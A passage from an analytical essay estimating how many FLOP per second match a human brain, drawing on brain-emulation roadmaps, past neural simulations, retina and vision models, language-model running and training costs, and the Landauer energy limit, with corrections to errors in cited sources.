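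Updating a neuron only when a spike arrives works best if a formula gives the neuron's state at the next spike directly. Such formulas exist for some simple models, including integrate-and-fire neurons, but the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are difficult to treat this way because their variables change continuously and affect one another. Large networks also have few quiet moments to skip. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets an input every 0.1 milliseconds on average. A program that updates the neuron at every input does as many updates as one that uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and also has to keep a queue of coming spikes.

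Carlsmith's count in effect combines the two methods, updating neurons at fixed time steps and synapses only when events occur. For 10^11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, that means 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 synapse updates per second. Updating every synapse at every step would take 10^19 updates per second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that treating synapses as events lowers the total computation by a few orders of magnitude, even if neurons are still updated at fixed steps.

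### A ladder of detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain onto a computer. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Nobody knew how much of the biology such a copy must include, so Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail and tried to estimate what emulating a human brain would require at each. They arrived at a FLOP/s figure for eight of the levels, and the table shows six of those.

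| Level | What the model tracks | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Brains in 1 exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | 10^8 groups of neurons, 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 | 1 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 | 10^-4 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^16 compartments, 100 chemicals in each | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 | 10^-7 |
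| 9. Protein complexes and their locations | 10^21 states | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 | 10^-12 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^-25 |

A population model represents each group of about a thousand neurons by its average activity and calculates how the groups influence one another. A spiking network represents every neuron and connection separately, usually with a simple neuron model such as integrate-and-fire.

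At the electrophysiology level, the model divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, each small enough to have roughly one voltage, and simulates the ion channels, currents and voltage in each. At the metabolome level, it also tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, their states and their positions in the cell. At level 10, the simulation moves every molecule separately, in time steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second.

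The copy would also need a simulated body and environment, but these add little to the total. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate around a hundred teraFLOPS for a complete body and several hundred for a convincing environment, which together is less than the population model requires.

Carlsmith doubted the roadmap's entry of 10^18 FLOP per second for spiking networks, and the roadmap's own inputs give 10^19 (10^15 connections × 10 FLOP per connection × 1,000 steps per second). The 10^22 for electrophysiology looks too high. Izhikevich estimated that the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate one millisecond, but the table uses 1,000 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond. Correcting this gives about 10^21. An appendix to the roadmap lists nearly the same model at only 1.2 × 10^18, apparently because it uses the FLOP count per millisecond as the count per second. Correcting that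 gives 1.2 × 10^21, close to the corrected table entry.

These slips matter less than the choice of level. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, participants roughly agreed that an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. On the table's figures that is 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, so 1 exaFLOPS would equal between one brain and a ten-millionth of one. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models. Two others thought an emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first, though most of a mature one could run at levels 4 and 5. John Fiala, who proposed the original version of the ladder, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain and level 6 or beyond was probably necessary to capture everything its ion channels and chemistry contribute.

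The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s from the roadmap, but this covers only levels 3 to 9. The roadmap's table goes one level further, to 10^43 FLOP/s, and so spans 28 orders of magnitude instead of 15. Leaving out the last level is reasonable, because simulating even one neuron atom by atom for a useful length of time looks unrealistic.

The upper end of the 2025 report's storage range, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, needs a bigger correction. It comes from the same appendix entry, a Hodgkin-Huxley model with 10^15 compartments and 14 bytes for each. Those inputs give 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14,000 terabytes. The published figure is too high by a factor of 10^11, the number of neurons, probably because the calculation included that number twice.

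### Counting the operations again in 2025

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* makes its own estimates using a method that Skocik and Long used in 2014. It counts the 16-bit arithmetic operations in the equations for one neuron and one synapse. It then multiplies each count by the number of neurons or synapses in the brain and by how often the program has to solve the equations.

The report compares two models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage drifts back towards its resting value between inputs, and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments and simulates them with Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Its synapses follow a model by Misha Tsodyks, Henry Markram and colleagues, in which spikes use up a synapse's store of resources, which refills over time.

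For a mouse, the result is 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or around 0.1 petaFLOPS and 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole brain. These figures almost certainly assume event-driven synapses, which are updated only when a spike arrives. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse cortex has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or some 4,400 synapses per neuron. Updating all of them every 0.1 milliseconds would take 44 million updates per second for each neuron. Even at one FLOP per update, that is more than ten times the upper estimate of 4 million FLOP/s.

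According to the report, emulating the human brain with fixed steps would take a large cluster, but one within the capabilities of systems like Colossus. The AI company xAI first built Colossus with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which have a combined theoretical peak of just over 100 exaFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. The requirement is therefore no more than about 10^20 FLOP/s. If each human neuron needs as much computation as a mouse neuron in the event-driven version, 86 billion of them would need about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and 1 exaFLOPS would equal roughly 3 to 40 brains. This is a rough extrapolation, and the FLOP/s estimate would be too low if human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons.

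Neither model gives an upper limit, because both omit the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons. They also omit lasting changes to synapses, so the emulated brain could not form new memories.

### Memory runs out first

A simulation has to store the state of every neuron and synapse and read it back constantly. Scaling the mouse figures up to the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives a memory requirement of 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip can calculate fast enough for a mouse brain but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so even the mouse would need several chips. The human brain would need about 4,500 to 9,000 chips just to hold its state.

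Twenty Rubin accelerators add up to 1 exaFLOPS. If each had 288 gigabytes of fast memory, together they would hold under 6 terabytes. A personal machine built from them would equal about 10,000 mouse brains by its FLOP/s rating, but its fast memory would have room for only three to six.

Memory has also grown much more slowly than computing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 teraFLOPS and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 1.74 exaFLOPS and about 5,400 terabytes, roughly 42,400 times the speed and 540 times the memory. El Capitan has enough memory for a simulation of the human brain as extrapolated from the mouse, but not for the spiking network that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated would need 8,000 terabytes.

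Adding detail to a simulation can increase the computation it needs far more than the memory. From the roadmap's spiking network model to its electrophysiological model, the FLOP/s estimate rises by a factor of 10,000, but memory rises by only a quarter. The spiking network model stores 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections, while the electrophysiological model stores one byte for each of 10^16 variables and updates them far more often. The estimates of FLOP/s and storage don't include the movement of data between chips, which can also slow a simulation badly.

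### What real simulations have cost

Simulations that have actually been run help check the estimates made on paper. Three from the 2000s, one by Izhikevich, one by Djurfeldt and colleagues, and one by Frye and colleagues, are useful because the roadmap lists both the machine and the speed.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
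| Izhikevich 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | Izhikevich | 27 processors of 3 gigahertz | 50 days |
| Djurfeldt 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Hodgkin-Huxley type, six compartments | IBM Blue Gene, 11.5 teraFLOPS used | 5,942 seconds |
| Frye 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Izhikevich | IBM Blue Gene/L, 4,096 processors | 10 seconds |

Izhikevich's simulation, which had to regenerate its connections because it lacked the memory to store them, had as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. Its 27 processors, running at 3 gigahertz for 50 days, went through about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles. A clock cycle is not a FLOP, and some of the cycles went into regenerating connections, but the total is consistent with the estimate of 10^17 to 10^18 updates from updating every synapse each millisecond.

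The run by Djurfeldt and colleagues used more detailed neurons. At 11.5 teraFLOPS for 5,942 seconds, it had about 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP available, or about 6 million for every synapse. At that rate, real-time simulation of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is close to the corrected figure for electrophysiology, although these neurons had only six compartments each instead of 10,000. The calculation uses the machine's nominal capacity, so it includes operations that the processors could have done while they were waiting.

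Frye and colleagues simulated more than four times as many synapses on a computer of the same family, and their simulation ran about 600 times closer to real time. They used a neuron model that needed less computation, updated synapses more efficiently and combined all the spikes travelling from one part of the machine to another into a single message. For a given number of synapses, the neuron model and the quality of the programming can therefore change the computation needed by a factor of a thousand or more.

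None of these runs could have reproduced a brain's behaviour, because none had the wiring of a real one. Izhikevich connected his neurons at random, and Sandberg and Bostrom report that other models of the period drew neuron properties from preset distributions instead of brain scans. Markram's Blue Brain Project aimed for more realism on a smaller scale. It used an IBM Blue Gene with 8,000 processors to model a single column of cortex, with about 10,000 realistically shaped neurons and 10^8 synapses.

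Hardware has since become large enough to simulate human-scale networks. In 2024 Lu and colleagues ran one on 14,000 GPUs, with simplified neurons and synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats such runs as feasibility tests, because nobody has a wiring diagram of the human brain to put into them. The largest region of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre.

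Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are designed to behave like neurons and to do work only when spikes occur. It supports 1.15 billion neurons, over 1 per cent of the number in a human brain, but only 128 billion synapses, about 0.1 per cent of even the lower estimate for a human. Each neuron has on average about 110 synapses, whereas human neurons have a thousand or more. A comparison based on neurons would therefore overstate the machine's size relative to a brain by a factor of ten or more.

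The simulations that have reproduced some animal behaviour are much smaller. Researchers have a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and models built from it have correctly predicted the roles of circuits involved in feeding and grooming. A single GPU can simulate a brain of that size. So far, reproducing behaviour has depended more on wiring data than on computing power.

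### An estimate that looks like a simulation

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* rates the human brain at up to 6.24 exaFLOPS. It includes detailed simulations, but only of small groups of neurons, often five or ten. Its whole-brain figures come from two separate calculations on paper.

The first estimate is 86 petaFLOPS to 1.72 exaFLOPS. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, roughly one for each synapse on the cell, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. That firing rate is the inverse of the shortest possible pause between spikes, so the calculation assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate all the time. With Carlsmith's average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 hertz, the result is about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, the familiar range from counting one FLOP per signal.

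The second calculation starts from how much information the brain could store. The paper assumes the brain can read out its whole memory every 50 milliseconds and that three 64-bit numbers pass through memory for each FLOP. With 7.48 × 10^18 bytes of storage, this gives 6.24 exaFLOPS. The storage figure assumes that neurons can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, though real spikes last about a millisecond. It also assumes that neurons form groups within groups, with each level multiplying the number of possible states. The paper's more conservative storage estimate, 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, would give about 7 petaFLOPS by the same method. Neither calculation is a good reason to set B at several exaFLOPS.

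### How much detail performance needs

As with the bricks in Carlsmith's bridge, the FLOP/s of a working emulation would be enough but not necessarily the minimum. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about ordinary computers. A program that imitates an old computer reproduces its memory and how its processor handles data, but not the electrical currents in its circuits. If only the answer to a sum matters, the new machine can calculate it directly and skip most of the old machine's steps.

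The method works because the details of the currents do not affect the logic, as long as each signal still counts as a one or a zero. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and brain emulation depends on finding a level at which it holds for neurons. It does not hold in a turbulent fluid, where small eddies can change the large-scale flow. Small disturbances can matter in the brain too, since stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's decision about what it senses. But this does not show that a model must include the chemistry inside each neuron.

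The two ends of the ladder also require different kinds of knowledge. The basic mechanics of single molecules are well understood, but modeling a brain at that level takes enormous computing power. Modeling whole brain regions takes much less, but the modeler has to know what each region does. Detailed simulation partly uses hardware to make up for missing understanding, and the roadmap predicts that the first emulations will include details that later ones can leave out. If that is right, the high figures for B measure the computing power needed to copy a brain without yet knowing which details matter. They are of little use for measuring personal AI, which does not copy anyone's neurons.

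Leaving out details can still cause problems. Skocik and Long found that the behaviour of Izhikevich's neuron model can change with the length of the time step, and that getting accurate results can take hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond. This would remove much or all of the model's apparent hundredfold reduction in computation compared with Hodgkin-Huxley. By Izhikevich's own count, his model can reproduce 21 features of real neurons' firing and Hodgkin-Huxley can reproduce 19, but his comparison covered only the cell body, so it doesn't establish whether a model can ignore what happens in the dendrites.

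Simulations of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* are still limited, even though computing power is plentiful. The worm has about 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, and about ten complete diagrams from individual worms now exist. At 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, the higher figure for the mouse, simulating the worm's whole nervous system would take about 10^9 FLOP/s, and a V100 chip could supply more than 80,000 times that. Yet according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the best models reproduce only certain basic behaviours, with a simulated body in a simulated environment.

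A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs. Recordings capture the activity of roughly half the worm's neurons at once, and many different settings of a model can fit the same recordings. Simeon and colleagues estimated in 2024 that models that learn purely from data would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist to predict the worm's activity well. Researchers could narrow the range of possible settings by stimulating individual neurons and measuring how the others react.

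So the worm supports the view that nobody yet knows which details a model can omit, but it gives no reason to raise B, because the missing piece is data. The worm may also be the best animal for finding out which details matter. Scaling the roadmap's metabolome figure down from 10^11 neurons to 300 gives about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than the rated speed of a single Rubin accelerator. With enough measurements, researchers could simulate the worm at several levels of the ladder and see at which level its behaviour starts to go wrong.

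## Estimates from matching what part of the brain does

A third way to estimate B starts from a program that already does the job of one part of the brain. Measure how much computing the program uses, work out what share of the brain it replaces, and scale up:

B = FLOP/s of the program / share of the brain that does the same job

If a program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, B is 10^13. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It is attractive because nobody has to decide which biological details matter, which is the source of most disagreement in estimates from neurons. If the program does the same work, any details it leaves out were unnecessary.

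A program often does only some of what a brain region does, and a good test score may hide the difference. Scaling up to the whole brain also assumes that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing for its size as the measured part. Size could mean mass, number of neurons or number of synapses, which give different estimates.

### Moravec's retina

The retina, the thin sheet of cells at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood circuits in the nervous system. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals to further layers of neurons, which process the image before sending the results to the brain through the optic nerve. This nerve is a bundle of about a million fibres, each the axon of one ganglion cell.

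Moravec had worked on robot vision and knew what such processing cost on a computer. He treated the retina as doing two things. It compares the brightness at each point with the brightness around it, which picks out edges, and it detects movement. In his experience, a program needed about 100 calculations to do either of these once. He assumed ten results per second for each fibre, because people stop seeing separate images at about that rate:

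10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

That is ten times the power of the original Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, according to the Foresight Institute post. Moravec acknowledged that people can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 a second instead of ten would make the estimate five times higher.

He scaled this figure up in two different ways. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he noted that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. He chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10^13 calculations per second for the whole brain. Later he used mass. He put the retina at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain about 75,000 times as heavy, and rounded the ratio up to 100,000:

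10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 calculations per second

The tenfold increase came entirely from the scaling factor. The "Moravec HEPP" of 10^13.5 is the midpoint of the two results on a logarithmic scale. If one calculation counts as one FLOP, a 1 exaFLOPS machine equals 10,000 brains by the later figure.

Even the mass of the retina is uncertain. Sarpeshkar's estimate is 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's. If the retina weighs 0.4 grams, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy, and B falls to 4 × 10^12.

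Merkle also used the retina in 1989. Like Moravec, he allowed 100 operations for each result, but he assumed 100 results per second, which gives the retina 10^10 operations per second. He then scaled by the number of nerve cells, taking 10^8 for the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 for the brain. The brain therefore has 100 to 10,000 times as many cells and performs 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, his method gives about 9 × 10^12. His estimate for the retina is ten times Moravec's, but his estimate for the brain is no higher because he scaled by cells. In the same article, his count of synaptic events gave 10^16 per second.

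Moravec argued against scaling by neuron count. The retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and he thought evolution could trade many small neurons for fewer large ones using the same energy and materials. Sandberg objected that comparing volumes is misleading because retinal tissue is built differently and under different constraints, and he preferred to count neurons. Neither choice is firmly justified, because nobody knows which physical quantity computing power scales with across different parts of the brain.

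The retina is also unrepresentative of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than most of the brain, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, while the cortex has denser connections and far more feedback. Some of these differences point to a higher B, but Moravec thought that vision's importance would have made the retina better optimised than average neural tissue, which would make his estimate too high. Several retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina.

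A clearer weakness is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to large changes in light level and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump. Moravec's program does none of this, so the 10^9 figure covers only part of what the retina does.

### Predicting what the retina sends

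One way to cover everything the retina does is to require a program to predict the spikes that ganglion cells send to the brain. Neural networks can now do this fairly well for some kinds of image. Batty and colleagues reported in 2017 that a two-layer network captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on salamander cells. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for the cells' own reliability.

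These networks use far more computing than Moravec estimated. The salamander network performs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell for one second. Most of that work is in its first layer, which many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells at once would take only slightly more, about 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP. Carlsmith used that larger group to estimate roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. The primate network needs about 10^5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step. Assuming a separate network for every cell, he estimated 10^8 FLOP/s per cell and 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

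The table shows what happens when he scales the three retina estimates up to the brain.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec (10^9) | From the salamander network (10^13) | From the primate network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
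| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The estimates in the table range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOPS, so 1 exaFLOPS is equivalent to anything from a million brains to a hundredth of one. The scaling factor accounts for about three of those eight orders of magnitude, and the choice of program for the other five.

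The estimate depends heavily on how many cells share a network. A typical experiment covers 5 to 15 cells, and if ten cells share the salamander network, it needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. The retina would then need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, some 200 times Carlsmith's figure, even though neither the biology nor the network's accuracy has changed. Carlsmith says he has no clear way to choose the number of cells.

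The networks could still be too simple, since they handle only small black-and-white images of a narrow range of scenes and leave out the eye's adjustment to changing light. But there is a stronger reason to think that they use too much computing. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 can process ten much larger colour images per second with half as much computing. It must detect edges to recognise objects, so it presumably does some of the retina's work and a good deal that the retina doesn't do. The people who built the retina models wanted to predict spikes accurately and had little reason to look for the smallest network that could do so.

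Carlsmith therefore treats the high figures as weak evidence. He also found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out would multiply the computation needed by 10,000 or 100,000. Some of the gap is probably due to the two methods measuring different tasks, since one covers finding edges, which is only part of what the retina does, and the other covers reproducing each cell's spikes, which may be more than the brain needs from the retina.

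### Hearing, movement and translation

Kurzweil applied the method to other parts of the brain in his 2005 book. Lloyd Watts, who had built working models of the brain regions that process sound, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 and got 10^14 for the whole brain. Since the share could be larger than 0.1 per cent, 1,000 is the maximum multiplier. But if those regions also do things that Watts's program could not, matching them would take more than 10^11 calculations per second.

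His other case was a University of Texas simulation of a piece of cerebellum with 10^4 neurons. It required about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, so 10^11 neurons would need 10^15. This method is closer to counting neurons than it looks. Izhikevich's simple neuron model also needs about 10^4 FLOP/s per cell, so the estimate may agree with others only because the programmers chose similarly simple neuron models. Scaling by neuron is also risky here because most cerebellar cells have few synapses.

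In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared neural networks for vision, speech recognition and translation with the parts of the brain that do comparable work. He concluded that a machine of about 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. Using several tasks is better than using one, because an error about the share of the brain devoted to vision need not affect the comparison for speech. But the comparisons share assumptions, such as Drexler's view that a typical piece of brain is less active for its volume than a working retina. They also all measure the computation needed to run a trained network.

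### Recognising pictures

Another comparison uses the visual cortex, a larger and more typical piece of brain. By 2020, image classifiers could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. EfficientNet-B2 includes the right label among its five best guesses for about 95 per cent of the pictures in a standard test, and one human who took the same kind of test managed 94.9 per cent. The network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, so Carlsmith estimated that the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that pace.

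The next step is to decide which part of the brain the network replaces. A 1995 estimate gives V1, the area of cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, about 3 × 10^8 neurons, or 0.3 per cent of the brain's total. If the network did everything V1 does, B would be about 3 × 10^12. More recent work on chimpanzees suggests that V1 may have up to ten times as many neurons, which would lower B to about 3 × 10^11. People also use later visual areas to recognise objects, and counting these would lower B further.

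The assumption that the network does everything V1 does is wrong. In mice, activity in V1 also depends on how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. In people, V1 fills in the missing stages of an apparent movement, which a simple classifier cannot do. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 V1 neurons in monkeys, and the image explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in spiking in only about half of them. Neurons in the visual cortex also keep learning, unlike the classifier.

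To allow for this, we can calculate what share of V1's work the network would have to do for B to reach a given value. With the 1995 neuron count, a share of 1 per cent gives a B of about 3 × 10^14. For B to reach 10^17, the top of the range from synapse counting, the share would have to be only one part in 30,000. That is possible, but it would mean that recognising objects is a tiny part of what the visual system does. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low, which seems about right.

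Some evidence suggests that the networks and the cortex work in related ways. Units in the early layers of classifiers respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as neurons in V1 do, and later units respond to curves and colours. Cadena and colleagues found that features from a network trained to classify pictures predicted 51.6 per cent of the explainable variation in monkey V1, slightly more than the 49.8 per cent predicted by a network trained directly on the neurons. But a partial match can mean little. Kording pointed out that noticing a computer is off at night is enough to explain half the variation in its transistors.

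Equal scores on a test don't establish equal ability either. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues tested image classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove helpful regularities such as familiar backgrounds, and performance fell by 40 to 45 per cent. Within about a year, Kolesnikov and colleagues had raised the best result by 25 per cent, with a model whose five guesses included the right label for 80 per cent of pictures. People can also tell apart far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. One estimate, which its author considered generous, is 30,000, and another study found that people know about 5,000 faces. Seeing also involves judging where objects are, what one could do with them and what will happen next.

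Some of these gaps are easier to estimate than others. A typical classifier receives about 150,000 numbers per picture, while the optic nerve has a million fibres. Handling seven times as many inputs might take about seven times as much computation, which is a small difference compared with the other uncertainties. Some of the network's computation may also be unnecessary. The chip maker Cerebras claimed that 50 to 98 per cent of the multiplications in neural networks are wasted on ordinary hardware because they multiply by zero. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much more computation a picture classifier would need to understand a scene.

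### Language models

Language models make the running cost easy to calculate. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Llama-3 405B, an open model from Meta, is dense, meaning that all of its 405 billion parameters are active for every token. At 100 tokens per second, it needs 2 × 405 × 10^9 × 100, or about 8.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

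Shiller suggests this model as one possible yardstick for a digital mind, and counts the processing of a 100-token sentence as one second of its mental life. But he gives the cost as 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, in both his text and his table. His footnote states the same rule of two FLOP per parameter, so the printed figure is ten times too high. His figure for the smaller Llama-2 7B, 1.4 × 10^12, follows the rule exactly. The slip changes the picture, because he lists the human brain at 10^15. As printed, the larger model needs 80 per cent as much computing as a brain, and the corrected figure is 8 per cent. (The table's entry for a mouse brain is wrong too, or at least doesn't match the text. Dividing the human figure by 1,000, as he proposes, gives 10^12, but the table has 7 × 10^13.)

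Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion at a time. At full utilisation, the three models compare as follows:

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second | Copies that 1 exaFLOPS could run |
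|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | 1.4 × 10^12 | about 710,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10^12 | about 160,000 |
| Llama-3 405B | 405 billion | 8.1 × 10^13 | about 12,000 |

Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-3 405B but needs less than a tenth of the arithmetic, though all its parameters still have to fit in memory.

The chosen speed of 100 tokens per second is much faster than people speak. Ordinary speech is two or three words a second, or perhaps four tokens, and at that rate Llama-3 405B needs only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Counting a person's silent thinking as well could justify a higher rate, but we can't work out that rate from a language model.

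Estimating B from these figures also requires knowing what share of the brain does what a language model does. If language takes up a tenth of the brain, Llama-3 405B at 100 tokens per second implies a B of about 8 × 10^14, and Kimi K2 about 6 × 10^13. (The first result happens to match Shiller's misprint, but he describes no such step.) However, no region of the brain performs the same tasks as a language model. Writing computer code or recalling an obscure fact involves much more of a person's brain than the language areas, so the right share would be larger and B smaller.

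The estimate also changes whenever engineers improve their methods. If a new model with 32 billion active parameters does everything a dense model with 405 billion did, the same reasoning lowers B by a factor of 13.

### Counting the cost of learning

A more ambitious comparison matches networks with brain regions by the total computation used in training. If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^25 FLOP in its first 10^9 seconds, or roughly 30 years. Language areas that make up a tenth of the brain would account for 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, took about 6 × 10^23. By this estimate, the models that first handled human language well were trained with an amount of computation close to what the brain's language areas perform in 30 years.

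The same pattern seems to hold for a monkey's visual cortex, which on similar assumptions uses about 10^21 FLOP while the animal grows up, about as much as OpenAI needed to train its image model CLIP. Brain scans add some support, since the internal activity of language models helps predict activity in people's language areas. The human brain also looks like an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain, with no obvious new component. Together, these points suggest that a learning system's abilities depend mainly on how much computation has gone into its training, and that neurons have no special advantage.

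The best reply is that the brain's side of the comparison already includes a value for B. The figure of 10^16 comes from about 10^14 synapses at 100 signals per second, which is near a neuron's maximum rate. At an average of one signal per second, the brain's total after 30 years is 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-3 had already used three times that. The full range of estimates from synapse counting puts the total between 10^22 and 10^26. One could defend the extra factor of 100 by arguing that artificial networks waste many operations where the brain uses few, but that is another uncertain estimate. The comparison is a weak test because it can place GPT-3 above the entire human brain or well below its language areas.

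Working backwards from the network avoids the circularity. Suppose that Chinchilla does the job of a tenth of the brain. Spreading its training computation over 10^9 seconds gives 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and multiplying by ten gives a B of 6 × 10^15. But running Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, at 100 tokens per second takes 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Multiplying that by ten gives a B of 1.4 × 10^14, about 40 times lower than the estimate from training.

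Part of the reason is that Chinchilla needed about 1.4 trillion tokens to learn its task, hundreds of times as many as a person hears, reads and thinks by the age of 30, and each token added to the computation used in training. The lower figure is the relevant one for hardware that only runs a finished model, but it describes a brain that has stopped learning.

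## Limits from the brain's energy use and internal communication

The estimates so far all depend on assumptions about what neurons compute, or about which program does the same job as which piece of brain. Two other methods start from the brain's energy use and internal communication. The energy method uses a law of physics to calculate how much computing the brain's 20 watts could power. The communication method is based on the number of messages neurons send and how much arithmetic a computer with similar traffic usually performs.

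### The price of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer cannot discard information for free. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible earlier states now lead to the same later one, so the cell no longer shows which it was. The second law of thermodynamics does not let that uncertainty simply vanish, and the surroundings have to absorb it as heat. The minimum energy for each bit is:

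E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain runs at about 310 kelvin, or 37 °C. Cold air outside the head doesn't help, because the brain has to shed its heat through the blood and skull, as the physicist Jess Riedel explains in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). The calculation is then:

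E = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules

20 watts / E ≈ 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second

Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives different figures, 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit and 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second. Multiplying by the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm gives both figures. The formula is correct earlier in the paper, so this was probably a calculator slip.

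The correction lowers his ceiling by a factor of 2.3, which strengthens a point he makes about synapses. He divides the ceiling among 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each and compares the result with the 1.2 million FLOP/s that the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs for one compartment. The corrected ceiling allows each synapse about 8.4 million bit erasures a second, only about seven for each FLOP the model needs. A conventional computer running the model for every synapse would therefore need more than the brain's 20 watts, even if it erased only 8 bits per FLOP.

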